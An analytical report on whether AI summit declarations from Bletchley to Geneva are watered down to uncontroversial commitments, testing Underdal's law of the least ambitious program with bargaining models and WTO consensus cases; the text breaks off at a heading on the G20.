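# Do international AI summit declarations reduce to uncontroversial commitments?

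## The AI summits, their declarations and the claim to be tested

The AI summits are international meetings about the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. Governments attend, along with AI companies, international organisations, researchers and some civil-society groups. Each summit so far has produced at least one declaration, a joint political statement by governments that creates no legal duty.

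A common complaint about AI summit declarations is that they contain nothing anyone would object to. The usual explanation is that everyone must consent to them. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explains that UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons decide by consensus, so "any single country can thwart an agreement" and any deal is likely to reflect the lowest common denominator. It is harder to say whether the same has happened at the AI summits, partly because they work differently.

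Much of the concern behind the series is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, most of them in the United States and China. A declaration on frontier AI that neither government has joined therefore leaves out most of the industry it is about, so people who make the complaint usually have one of these two countries in mind.

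### The series so far

The theme has changed with the host. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit", France an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) interpret the change in names as a move away from governance and safety and towards innovation and national AI champions.

| Summit | Host | Theme | Text | Endorsers |
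|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Safety of frontier AI | Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Leaders' declaration with an annex; ministerial statement | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU |
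| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Statement | 58 or 61 countries, depending on the count, and two regional bodies |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Access to AI and its benefits | Declaration | 88 countries and organisations at first, later 91 |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | None announced | |

The country counts in the last column vary by source and date. On the day the Paris summit closed, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries. Two days later, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) reported 61, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Headlines about New Delhi often gave 88 countries, but India's IT minister counted 86 countries and two international organisations,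 according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) later put the total at 91.

Which countries signed matters more than how many did. China is on the Bletchley list and endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts, but it is on neither Seoul list. The United States endorsed every text except the Paris one, so only the Bletchley and New Delhi texts have both countries' backing.

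The fullest official account of the Geneva summit is *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), which BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, published in August. It lists two priorities, using AI to drive prosperity for all and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025. The page mentions only "potential initiatives and outcomes" as results and does not mention a declaration. In July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rosti said that Switzerland wanted to establish stable and effective processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026).

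Preparations have mostly been consultations. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) draws on 55 written submissions and a roundtable that Swiss officials helped to moderate in April. One of those officials, Ambassador Thomas Schneider, recalls in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that he also led the negotiations among 55 countries on the Council of Europe's AI convention. Business News This Week's *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership* describes the most recent preparatory event, a roundtable on public AI infrastructure in Bengaluru on 1 December 2026. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

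### How governments make a declaration

No charter governs the summits. Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo by thirty authors, that the summits had been held regularly "without a formal structure" and depended heavily on the host government. The host chooses the theme and sends the invitations. It normally also writes the first draft of the declaration, and so decides what the other participants argue about.

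In the usual diplomatic routine, the host then sends its draft to the invited governments, revises it in response to their comments, and sends it round again. Disputed wording goes in square brackets. If states promise "[mandatory] testing" in a draft, every delegation knows that at least one of them has not accepted the word "mandatory". The brackets come off when the objector gives way or when the others change or drop the word. It is often unclear how closely each AI summit followed this routine, because hosts seldom publish their working drafts.

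If agreement seems unlikely, the host can issue a chair's summary in its own name, which needs nobody else's approval. The UK government published one, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), in addition to the Bletchley declaration.

Most of the work on a declaration's text happens before any leader arrives, as the European Union's papers for the Paris summit show. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that the Council's secretariat put the statement before the member states' ambassadors on 4 February 2025 as a non-binding instrument. The next day, the secretariat asked governments in writing whether they authorised the European Commission to endorse the text for the Union. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records two extensions,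 then unanimous approval at 7:09 pm on 6 February. On 7 February, delegations received the text "to be adopted" in Paris, with a small change to its title. The summit opened on 10 February. Evidence of bargaining over the wording is therefore more likely to be found in the weeks before a summit than in the speeches at it.

A state's power to object depends on how the text becomes final. Under consensus, the meeting adopts a text without a vote if no participant formally objects, so a single state can block it. Under open signature, the host publishes a text and governments decide whether to sign, so a state that dislikes it can only decline to join.

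Switzerland used open signature in June 2024 at a summit on peace in Ukraine. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Summit on Peace in Ukraine joint communique on a peace framework* (2024) calls itself a "living document" that any state could join later, even if it had not attended, and that any state could leave. The Swiss also treated silence as consent, so an early count can include governments that had not replied. Their first list had 84 names. Jordan and Iraq came off it the same day and Rwanda the day after, and by late September fourteen others had joined, for a total of 95.

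The AI summits fall between consensus and open signature. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of "the countries represented", so attending amounted to endorsing, which looks like consensus. Yet New Zealand joined almost a year later, which looks like open signature. In Paris, the United States and Britain did not sign, and the statement was issued in the names of the other signatories. An objector at an AI summit therefore has no strict veto, but it can withhold its signature, which gives it more influence the more the host wants it to sign.

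### What the verbs require

A declaration creates no legal duty, so its strength depends mostly on its verbs. The ranking below runs roughly from strong to weak, and diplomats could disagree about the order in the middle.

- "Shall" is treaty language. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention each party shall destroy the chemical weapons it owns, and a party that keeps them breaks international law.
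- "Agree to" is a political promise of a particular act. Had the governments at Bletchley agreed to meet again in 2024, failing to meet would have broken a promise. In the actual text they "look forward to" it.
- "Resolve to" expresses an intention. The Bletchley signatories resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, which calls for some support but sets no sum and no date.
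- "Recognise" asks a signatory to accept that something is so. Ministers in Seoul recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI, and a government could sign that and establish none.
- "Take note of" asks it to acknowledge that something exists. Leaders in Seoul noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by companies, without promising anything themselves.

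The word "shall" does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration or in any of the three texts reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

A qualifier can undo a commitment made with a strong verb. The Bletchley text uses "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" five times, once in the middle of a resolution to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. It also matters who is supposed to act. When governments "encourage all relevant actors" to be transparent about dangerous capabilities, the work falls to the companies.

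### The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

The claim to be tested is that AI summit declarations reduce to uncontroversial commitments because every participant must consent to them. On this account, when a powerful state objects to a passage, the others weaken it for everyone because they would rather have that state's signature than the original wording. The political scientist Arild Underdal called the bargaining argument behind this claim the law of the least ambitious program. It holds that where all must agree, the least willing party sets the limit of the agreement.

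In this report, a commitment is uncontroversial if it asks no signatory to do anything it opposes or was not already doing. A statement recognising that AI carries risks meets this definition. But the ministers in Seoul also said they planned to work on thresholds for severe risk and aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. If any of their governments had no such work under way, that commitment was not uncontroversial in this sense, even if none of them opposed it.

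The claim is also different from saying that declarations achieve nothing. AI100, a long-running study of artificial intelligence based at Stanford University, concluded in November 2026 that the summit texts have neither legal force nor normative effect, according to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026). That may be right, but it would not explain why the texts have no effect, since a strongly worded text that nobody objected to can also go unheeded.

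If a state objects and the others still want a text, there are four possible results. The claim predicts dilution, in which the drafters weaken the text for all signatories so that the objector will accept it. In a refusal, the objector does not sign and the others adopt the text without it. In recorded dissent, the objector still takes part, and the adopted text states that one participant disagrees. In outvoting, a majority or a ruling by the chair adopts the text despite the objection. Only dilution lowers the commitment for states that were willing to go further. A refusal reduces the number of states the text covers, but the wording can stay as strong as it was.

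A host may weaken a draft to secure a reluctant government's signature and still not get it, which leaves the other signatories with a weaker text.

Three pieces of evidence together make a good case that a declaration was diluted: a government's known objection, a matching change from one draft to the next, and that government's signature on the final text. Suppose a draft has governments agree to test frontier models before release, one government says publicly that it will not accept compulsory testing, the next draft merely notes the value of testing, and that government signs. Dilution would then be hard to dispute. If there were no known objection, the drafters may have had their own reasons for the change, and without the drafts nobody can show that the text was ever stronger. Delay is much weaker evidence. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*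 (2026) reports that the New Delhi text came out late on a Saturday when most people had expected it on the Friday, which suggests late bargaining but not what the bargaining was about.

The test will miss some cases. A host that knows what Washington or Beijing will reject can leave it out of the first draft, and then no later draft will show a change. The expected objection has still shaped the text, but the best evidence of that would be officials' accounts or the host's earlier plans. A lack of dilution in the drafts is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than dilution would be for it.

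The main rival explanation is that the host never wanted a stronger text, which can also be checked against the host's earlier plans. Before the New Delhi summit, NDTV reported that India would push an "AI for All" approach built on accessibility, affordability and cooperation. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) found that the outcome "closely mirrors" that approach. This supports the rival explanation but doesn't prove it, because a host can also choose aims that it expects others to sign. For Geneva, the comparison can start earlier, because Switzerland announced its two broad priorities ten months before the summit. Neither priority calls for a specific commitment from governments, so if a Geneva declaration turns out mild, blaming an objector will first require evidence that Switzerland had asked for more.

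## Why the least willing state can set the level of an agreement

### Underdal's law

Underdal proposed the law of the least ambitious program in a 1980 book on fisheries in the North-East Atlantic. Under this law, when all significant parties have to agree and they judge a measure by itself, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, 2006).

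Both conditions matter. The least enthusiastic party cannot block the others if they can go ahead without it. If a measure is not judged by itself, the others can offer a reluctant state money or a favour on another issue in return for its consent. Underdal also assumed that governments compare the consequences they expect and that each cares only about its own gains. He regarded these assumptions as useful simplifications and did not claim that states always behave this way.

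The law also applies only if negotiators can rank proposals on a single scale. Hovi and Sprinz call one program more ambitious than another if it involves more parties, more issues, stricter rules or more authority above the state, other things being equal, but often they aren't. For example, it would be hard to say whether a vague declaration on every use of AI is less ambitious than a strict one on chatbots alone.

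In 1998 Underdal added that only pivotal states, the ones an agreement cannot do without, have a veto in practice. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. Hovi and Sprinz cite the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which entered into force although the United States had rejected it.

### Five states and one level

Suppose five states are negotiating how strictly to test frontier AI models, and the level they choose will apply to all of them. If they reach no agreement, the level is 0. States 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9 are each named after the level they want.

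A state dislikes a level more the further it is from the state's ideal, so it accepts any level at least as close to that ideal as 0, the outcome if the talks fail. State 1's ideal is level 1. Levels 0 and 2 are both one step away, so it will just about accept level 2. Level 3 is two steps away, so it would rather have no agreement. By the same reasoning, the highest level any state will accept is twice its ideal.

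| State | Highest level it accepts | Effect on it of moving from level 2 to level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2 | Loses 3 |
| State 5 | 10 | Gains 3 |
| State 6 | 12 | Gains 3 |
| State 8 | 16 | Gains 3 |
| State 9 | 18 | Gains 3 |

Four of the five states would accept any level up to 10, but all five can agree only on levels up to 2. More enthusiasm from the more willing states would not raise this ceiling, which would still be 2 if State 9 wanted level 20. If State 1 came to want 2 instead of 1, the ceiling would rise to 4. On this account, people who want a stronger declaration should try to persuade the most reluctant government, since further persuading governments that already agree with them would not raise the ceiling.

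The agreement should fall somewhere between level 1 and the ceiling of 2, because all five states prefer level 1 to anything lower. If State 1 can make a final offer that the others must take or leave, it will offer 1, the level it wanted. If the others can make the final offer, they can push State 1 up to about 2. States can therefore gain a little by controlling the draft, even when one state has a veto.

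Without State 1, the ceiling rises to 10, State 5's limit. The remaining four could settle anywhere between 5 and 9, depending on how they bargain. We assume they adopt 7, the average of the levels they want.

### When it is worth leaving the objector out

A rule at level 7 that misses most of the industry may achieve less than a rule at level 2 that covers all of it. Let *s* be the share of frontier AI development that takes place in State 1. A crude measure of what an agreement achieves is its level multiplied by the share of development it covers. With State 1 inside, that is 2 × 1 = 2. With State 1 outside, it is 7(1 − *s*). Exclusion is better if

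7(1 − *s*) > 2, which means *s* < 5/7, or about 0.71.

If State 1 has half of the world's frontier development, the other four achieve 3.5 without it and should proceed on their own. If it has 80 percent, they achieve only 1.4 without it and should accept level 2 to keep it in. A state can therefore be very large without being pivotal in Underdal's sense. Applying the threshold to a real country would require measuring *s*, and the result could differ considerably depending on whether the measure was computing power, leading models or revenue.

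The threshold also depends on how states react after State 1 leaves, which the formula does not include. The other four might fear that strict testing will drive AI companies to State 1, and lower their own ambition. If they drop from 7 to 4, exclusion is better only when *s* is below 0.5, and if they drop to 3, only when *s* is below a third. State 1 wanted some testing, though, and might do it unprompted. If it adopts level 1 and the others stay at 7, the threshold rises to about 0.83.

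Multiplying level by coverage is also questionable for some risks. If one badly tested model can cause a disaster that crosses borders, carefully testing 60 percent of models may remove much less than 60 percent of the danger. The case for keeping a large objector in the agreement is then stronger than the formula implies, provided that level 2 would prevent any harm.

Writers on environmental treaties have debated the same choice for decades. Scott Barrett predicted in 1994 that such agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow, and VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* says climate negotiators have since confirmed this "with depressing regularity". Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, favours narrow agreements, arguing that overcoming Underdal's law requires limiting participation to the countries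 that matter most. Barrett (2018), using a model of consensus treaties, concludes that countries will often do better with a treaty that everyone joins, even though its terms must then be modest. His result requires a somewhat weaker assumption about the rationality of states than such models usually make.

Victor's advice works well when the reluctant countries are minor ones that negotiators can leave out, but for frontier AI the suspected objectors, the United States and China, are also the countries that matter most. A small group that included both would have fewer states to satisfy, but its agreement might be no stronger than a larger group's.

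### Paying for consent

The table also shows why the five states need not stay at level 2. If they move to level 5, State 1 loses three units and the other four gain 12 between them. If the units are comparable, the four could give State 1 something worth slightly more than 3, or a little over 0.75 each if split equally, and all five would be better off. With compensation, the best level for the group as a whole is 6, the middle state's ideal. If they moved from 6 to 7, three states would lose one unit each and only two would gain one.

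In this kind of diplomacy, states rarely pay each other money for consent. They more often use issue linkage, which means winning a reluctant state's consent on one matter by giving it something on another. For example, State 1 might accept stricter testing if the others gave its companies easier access to advanced chips. Linkage can also take the form of a threat. In trade talks, large economies have both offered access to their markets and threatened to restrict it.

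Underdal accepted that arguments, side-payments and pressure could move a reluctant party. He still thought international decision-making favours those who oppose new measures, because the burden of proof falls on the states that want them.

Hovi and Sprinz describe a European case in which the least willing state lost that advantage. In the 1980s the European Community negotiated a directive on pollution from large combustion plants, which required unanimity. Britain was the least ambitious member. The other governments compensated the countries that had sided with Britain, but not Britain itself, and once it was isolated it made concessions. This suggests that some objectors hold out only while others side with them. The tactic also worked in a community whose members would keep meeting on hundreds of other subjects, which makes isolation damaging in a way that it may not be at a two-day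 summit.

The arithmetic leaves out some difficulties with linkage. Each of the four willing states would prefer the other three to provide the reward. State 1 has a reason to exaggerate its reluctance, and once it has been rewarded, State 5 may raise objections to get a reward too. Offering every state the same terms is the obvious response, but Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that a multilateral agreement does this however hard states find it to comply, so it gives incentives to governments that did not need them. Separate deals avoid this waste, but somebody has to negotiate each one.

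### Where the law fails

Hovi and Sprinz accept that Underdal's reasoning fits many cases, but they give four reasons why it fits fewer than people assume.

The simplest way to keep the least willing state from setting the level of an agreement is to vote. The parties to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, can ban trade in a species by a two-thirds majority. But voting is less common in practice than on paper. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47 percent of cases and the rule states followed in 79 percent. Governments seem to seek general agreement even where they could outvote an objector, perhaps because they want the objector to carry out the decision.

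Two more of their reasons concern what happens if talks fail. The law assumes that each state then goes its own way, but often an existing rule stays in force, and states can use the veto to protect it. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in place, a single permanent member that supported them could block their removal.

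The rule in force may also be stricter than any proposal under discussion. In 1996 and 1997 Britain led a group of governments that wanted to limit the effects of rulings by the European Court of Justice. Their program was the least ambitious available, but it failed because it needed unanimity. In the five-state example, if level 7 were already in force and changing it required all five states to agree, State 1 could not lower it alone.

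AI summit declarations get little of this protection, because an earlier declaration does not stay in force until everyone agrees to amend it. A government that liked a sentence in one summit's declaration cannot veto the next host's decision to leave it out.

The last reason is the order of votes. Suppose State 5 and State 8 negotiate alone, each proposes its own ideal level, and both prefer either proposal to no agreement. If they vote on level 8 first, State 5 can reject it because it knows that State 8 will then accept level 5. If they vote on level 5 first, State 8 rejects it for the same reason, and they agree on level 8. The proposal voted on last therefore wins, but the order only affects the choice among levels that every state can accept, so it could not bring State 1 up to level 7.

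### Why states keep shallow promises

Showing that signatories did what they promised does little to defend a modest declaration, because the promises may have been easy to keep. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties, with hardly any punishment for those that don't, and who concluded that enforcement was unimportant. Downs and his colleagues accepted the finding but attributed it to governments' tendency to choose treaties that they can keep without much effort.

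They compare this to a school district that has cut its orchestra's rehearsals. A school board member counts about as few wrong notes at its concerts as at those of a rival district that made no cuts, and she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not considered that her own district's orchestra may have switched to easier pieces.

For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what a state would have done, so they suggest estimating it from the situation when the treaty was signed or from the trend before then. This report's definition of an uncontroversial commitment uses the same idea, since it includes promises to do what a government was already doing. If a government sets up a laboratory to test AI models and later signs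 a promise to test them, it will comply perfectly, but the promise will have changed nothing.

Deeper commitments are harder to sustain because states are more tempted to cheat on them. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by suspending the agreement. A 5 percent cut holds if both expect the punishment to last two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even if punishment lasts forever, the deepest cut that holds is about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's inputs, but the relationship is more general. It implies that states which cannot or will not punish one another should make only shallow promises.

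Downs and colleagues take some of their evidence from environmental agreements. They cite research which found that the cuts required in the early years of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, were ones that polluters were already prepared to make. The Mediterranean Plan, an anti-pollution agreement, is closer to what critics suspect of the AI summits. Its members reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. Downs and colleagues concede that some arms treaties were exceptions, making deep cuts without any provision for enforcement, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet bloc made those cuts easier than they looked.

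This makes it harder to blame shallow declarations on an objector. Without enforcement, the other states might choose level 2 even if State 1 did not exist, because none of them trusts the rest to keep a promise at level 7.

### Why a wider agreement can also be a deeper one

Downs and colleagues suggest that an agreement might be deeper if it left out states that would often break it, but they admit that they do not know whether states must choose between depth and a large membership. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that often they need not. The choice arises when every member has to make the same level of commitment. If commitments can differ, a reluctant state can promise less without causing the others to do the same.

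His numerical example has five polluting states. Four would each like to emit 1 unit, and the fifth, a heavier polluter, would like to emit 2. Each wants the others to emit nothing.

| | Four-state treaty | Five-state treaty |
|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the other three lighter polluters | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Heavier polluter | 2.00, outside the treaty | 1.34 |
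| Total emissions | 3.47 | 2.18 |

When the heavier polluter is in the treaty, three of the other states cut pollution further than they would have without it, because they benefit from its cuts and are willing to give up more in return. The state that drafts the treaty keeps some of the gain and pollutes slightly more.

The same change improves the result in the AI example. If State 1 promises level 2 and the other four promise 7, the average level weighted by share of development is 7(1 − *s*) + 2*s*, or 7 − 5*s*, where *s* is State 1's share. If State 1 has half of frontier development, the average is 4.5, compared with 3.5 if the others exclude it and 2 if everyone adopts its limit. Climate diplomacy has moved in this direction through pledge-and-review, in which each government sets its own target and reports on it.

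Gilligan recognises that some agreements need a common level. A currency union has one money supply, and European governments argued about whether a committed core should go ahead first. For AI, the definition of a dangerous capability might also need to be common, since separate national definitions would be of little use. Separate levels may also be hard to sustain if the four willing states worry that companies will move to State 1.

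A more serious limitation in applying Gilligan's model to the summits is its assumption that the treaty fails, and bargaining continues, if any invited state refuses. The heavier polluter signs only because of this assumption, since it would be better off outside the treaty, where it could benefit from the others' cuts and make none. At an AI summit the other states can go ahead, so a state in the same position could stay out.

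### What changes when the text is open and binds nobody

Underdal's unanimity requirement does not apply under open signature, so State 1 cannot stop the other four states from adopting a text at level 7. If they adopt one at level 2 instead, they must have chosen it because they or the host consider State 1 pivotal.

A summit also changes the alternative to signing. In the basic example, State 1 compares a proposal with no agreement at all, whereas at a summit the others will sign even if it refuses. If their text will shape the standards that its companies meet abroad, State 1 may prefer to join and soften the text, and it may even accept a level above 2 to avoid being left with 7. If the text will not affect it, refusing does it little harm beyond some embarrassment.

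A state can also promise more than it intends to do, because a declaration creates no legal duty. Suppose that every government expects to carry out a quarter of what it signs. Under a level 7 text, State 1 then expects to act at level 1.75, which is below its limit of 2, so all five states can sign. The text is much stricter on paper than the level 2 text they could have agreed under a binding treaty, but it achieves less. Phrases such as "as appropriate" have a similar effect, because they let governments sign the same sentence and apply it at different levels.

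Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad (2006), in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms*, compared binding and non-binding bodies that dealt with the North Sea, air pollution and fisheries subsidies. They found that ambitious norms were easier to reach in the non-binding bodies, mainly because participation was more flexible. Lower worries about the cost of compliance mattered less. Flexible participation favours a strong text that some states refuse over a diluted one that all accept, because the willing states can write what they want and let the others stay away.

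Strong wording may still do little by itself. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compares a European Union directive on emissions with the UN's Sofia Protocol, a softer agreement on air pollution. The directive cut emissions more, and the protocol's apparent effect came from EU rules that applied to some of the same countries. The effects of AI declarations are similarly hard to isolate, because the EU members that sign them must also obey the EU's AI law.

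Linkage remains possible, since governments at an AI summit also deal with each other on trade, chips and defence, and could offer concessions there in return for a signature. But few would concede much for a signature that creates no duty. A host can more easily offer a reluctant government a change to the wording, which mostly disadvantages the other signatories. Dilution is therefore most likely when the host badly wants one particular signature and the other governments do not care enough about the original wording to defend it.

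## Trade: blocking and coercion under the consensus rule

Any one of the 166 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can block a decision by objecting to it, a power no government has at an AI summit. If a reluctant state reduces agreements to what nobody opposes, the effect should be easier to find in trade than in AI. Trade negotiators have sometimes weakened a text to keep an objector, but they have also abandoned the text, offered the objector concessions on another issue, or made refusal too damaging for it.

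### What a member accepts by staying silent

The WTO's consensus rule grew out of practice under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 agreement that the WTO replaced in 1995. In *The Role of Consensus in GATT/WTO Decision-making*, Footer considers the most striking aspect of the WTO to be how far it preserved GATT's law and practice.

Under the treaty footnote quoted in Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, only a formal objection from a member "present at the meeting when the decision is taken" prevents consensus. A government that dislikes a decision therefore counts as agreeing if it stays silent or misses the meeting.

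Members may also vote if they cannot reach consensus. *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026), from South Centre, a research organisation set up by developing countries, describes this as the fallback, but members do not use it in practice. *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) recommends backing the search for consensus with "a visible shadow of a vote", so that objectors know that other members might outvote them.

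WTO members can adopt binding law. Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the main trade agreements bind every member, and a government that thinks another has broken one can bring a formal dispute. Enforcement has weakened because the WTO's appeals body has no judges left. Even so, a government that lets a trade agreement through takes on duties that other members can hold it to, and therefore has more reason to object than it would at an AI summit.

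The consensus rule gives every member the same formal veto, but *Decision-Making in the World Trade Organization* points out that members differ in their ability to maintain one. A small exporter that blocks a decision alone has to withstand pressure from the countries that buy its goods, while a large importer faces much less pressure.

### How the Uruguay Round ended

*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) argues that powerful states have used consensus to push through their own agenda. It distinguishes law-based bargaining, in which states keep to the formal rules and benefit roughly equally, from power-based bargaining, in which they also use power from outside the rules, such as the size of their markets. This power gives stronger states more weight in the outcome, although it isn't formally counted, and some states may end up worse off than before.

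His main evidence is the end of the Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the WTO. The United States and the European Communities, the EU's predecessor, wanted every country to accept the whole package of new agreements. Many developing countries might have preferred to keep the old GATT, which had narrower obligations. The two powers then left the old GATT and joined the new agreement. A country that stayed in the old GATT would have kept its rights under it, but they would no longer have covered the two largest markets.

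The five-state example shows why such a country might consent. State 1 wants level 1 and would lose one unit if the level stayed at 0, so it accepts nothing above level 2. Now suppose the other four leave the existing arrangement, ending market access worth three units to State 1. State 1 would then lose four units by staying out instead of one, so it would accept any level up to 5. If the others propose level 4, State 1 loses three units by signing and four by refusing, so it signs, even though this leaves it two units worse off than before the talks.

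All five states would have consented, and an observer who saw only the adopted text might conclude that level 4 was uncontroversial. Underdal's law would still hold in a narrow sense, since the agreement does not exceed what the least willing state accepts. But the other states would have changed what that state was willing to accept.

Steinberg's interpretation of this as coercion seems more convincing to me than the view that it was ordinary linkage, with market access as the reward for accepting the new rules. Renewing the access would have been an offer if exporters had not already been entitled to it. But GATT members had that access by treaty, and the two powers had to leave the treaty to end it, which makes taking it away look more like a threat.

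Steinberg also finds that trade rounds have started with law-based bargaining and that power matters most at the end, when negotiators produce binding law. An AI declaration resembles the start of a round more than the end. It may set topics for later work, but it creates no duties that would justify threatening another country's market access.

### India and the Trade Facilitation Agreement

WTO members agreed on the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which simplifies customs procedures, at their 2013 conference in Bali. In July 2014 India blocked its adoption into WTO law. The others had to wait until November, when India lifted its objection after a deal on public food stocks, which governments buy and hold to secure their food supply.

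This is better described as linkage than as dilution. India objected and then consented after winning a concession, but the concession was about food stocks, not customs. Dilution would mean that negotiators had softened a customs obligation between Bali and November to satisfy India, and the deal on food stocks explains India's change of position without that.

Governments that cared about the rules on food stocks made concessions on them to get an agreement on customs. Those concessions are not visible in the Trade Facilitation Agreement alone, but someone who looked at WTO rules as a whole might say that India had weakened them after all.

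India also had influence because the WTO needed consensus twice, first on the agreement at Bali, which India accepted, and then to make it law. By then, the other members had a finished agreement to lose. A summit declaration has no second stage like this, because the others need nothing more from a government once it has endorsed the declaration.

The agreement took effect despite the delay. In the Hangzhou communiqué (2016), the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes India, promised to ratify it by the end of the year. In the Hamburg declaration (2017), they welcomed its entry into force.

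### Conferences without a declaration

At Hamburg, the G20 leaders also promised to work with all WTO members to make the organisation's next ministerial conference a success. Ministers met in Buenos Aires later that year and failed to agree on a declaration. The lowest common denominator can be no text at all, either because the least willing government prefers that or because the others find what it would accept too weak.

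WTO members can also block an agreement that would not require them to change their own policies. This has happened to the Investment Facilitation for Development Agreement, which is meant to make it easier for foreign companies to invest. More than 120 members support it and asked to add it to Annex 4 of the WTO Agreement, which contains agreements that bind only the members that accept them. Additions to the annex require consensus, so a single objector can keep the agreement out.

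This has happened to other agreements too. According to Van den Bossche, South Africa, Türkiye and a few other members blocked the first request by a group of 66 to add an electronic commerce agreement to the same annex in February 2025.

A government might block an agreement that places no obligations on it because it worries that the members of a smaller group will write rules that everyone later has to follow, or because it wants to keep its consent as something to trade. Whatever the reason, the objection kept the investment agreement out of WTO law without weakening its text. The agreement's supporters issued a joint ministerial declaration in March 2026, which China's commerce ministry called a significant step towards putting the agreement into practice (MOFCOM, *14th WTO Ministerial Conference Concluded in Yaoundé*, 2026).

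The WTO's most recent ministerial conference, held in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026, drew nearly 2,000 trade officials but closed without an overall declaration or agreement on its core priorities (World Economic Forum, *MC14 in Yaoundé*, 2026). Ministers did adopt three decisions. Members had already endorsed two of them in Geneva, one on small economies and one on special treatment for developing countries (Goh, *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations*, 2026). The third, on fisheries subsidies, was an agreement to keep negotiating and make recommendations to the next conference (India Shipping News, *The 14th Ministerial Conference of the WTO concluded on March 30, 2026*, 2026). These decisions come close to the uncontroversial commitments that critics describe.

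The main dispute was over a moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. It would lapse unless members renewed it. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) reports that the United States first wanted a permanent extension and then a long one, while Brazil would accept only about two years. The United States refused the shorter extension, and the moratorium expired.

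Underdal's law predicts that the two sides would have settled on about two years, because Brazil was the less ambitious party and could accept that length. Instead the United States, the more ambitious party, rejected the modest agreement and got none. It may have hoped for a better offer later, or expected to get what it wanted from a group of willing countries. Goh, writing for the Third World Network, a campaigning organisation, blames the American strategy for the collapse of the whole conference. Down To Earth's account of the moratorium supports part of that charge, but Brazil's refusal to go further was also necessary for the deadlock.

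Hovi and Sprinz's point that a veto can protect an existing rule applies only if the rule continues when talks fail. This rule had an expiry date, so the lack of consensus ended it.

Ministers sent the unfinished work, including a draft declaration on WTO reform, back to Geneva. According to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Ends Without Breakthrough on Core Issues* (2026), the ministers hoped for progress by a meeting expected around mid-May. In July, South Centre sorted members' reform proposals into four groups by their effect on the consensus rule. Some would require amending the WTO's founding treaty, and others would need only new rules of procedure or arrangements outside it.

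### The G20 drops its pledge against protectionism

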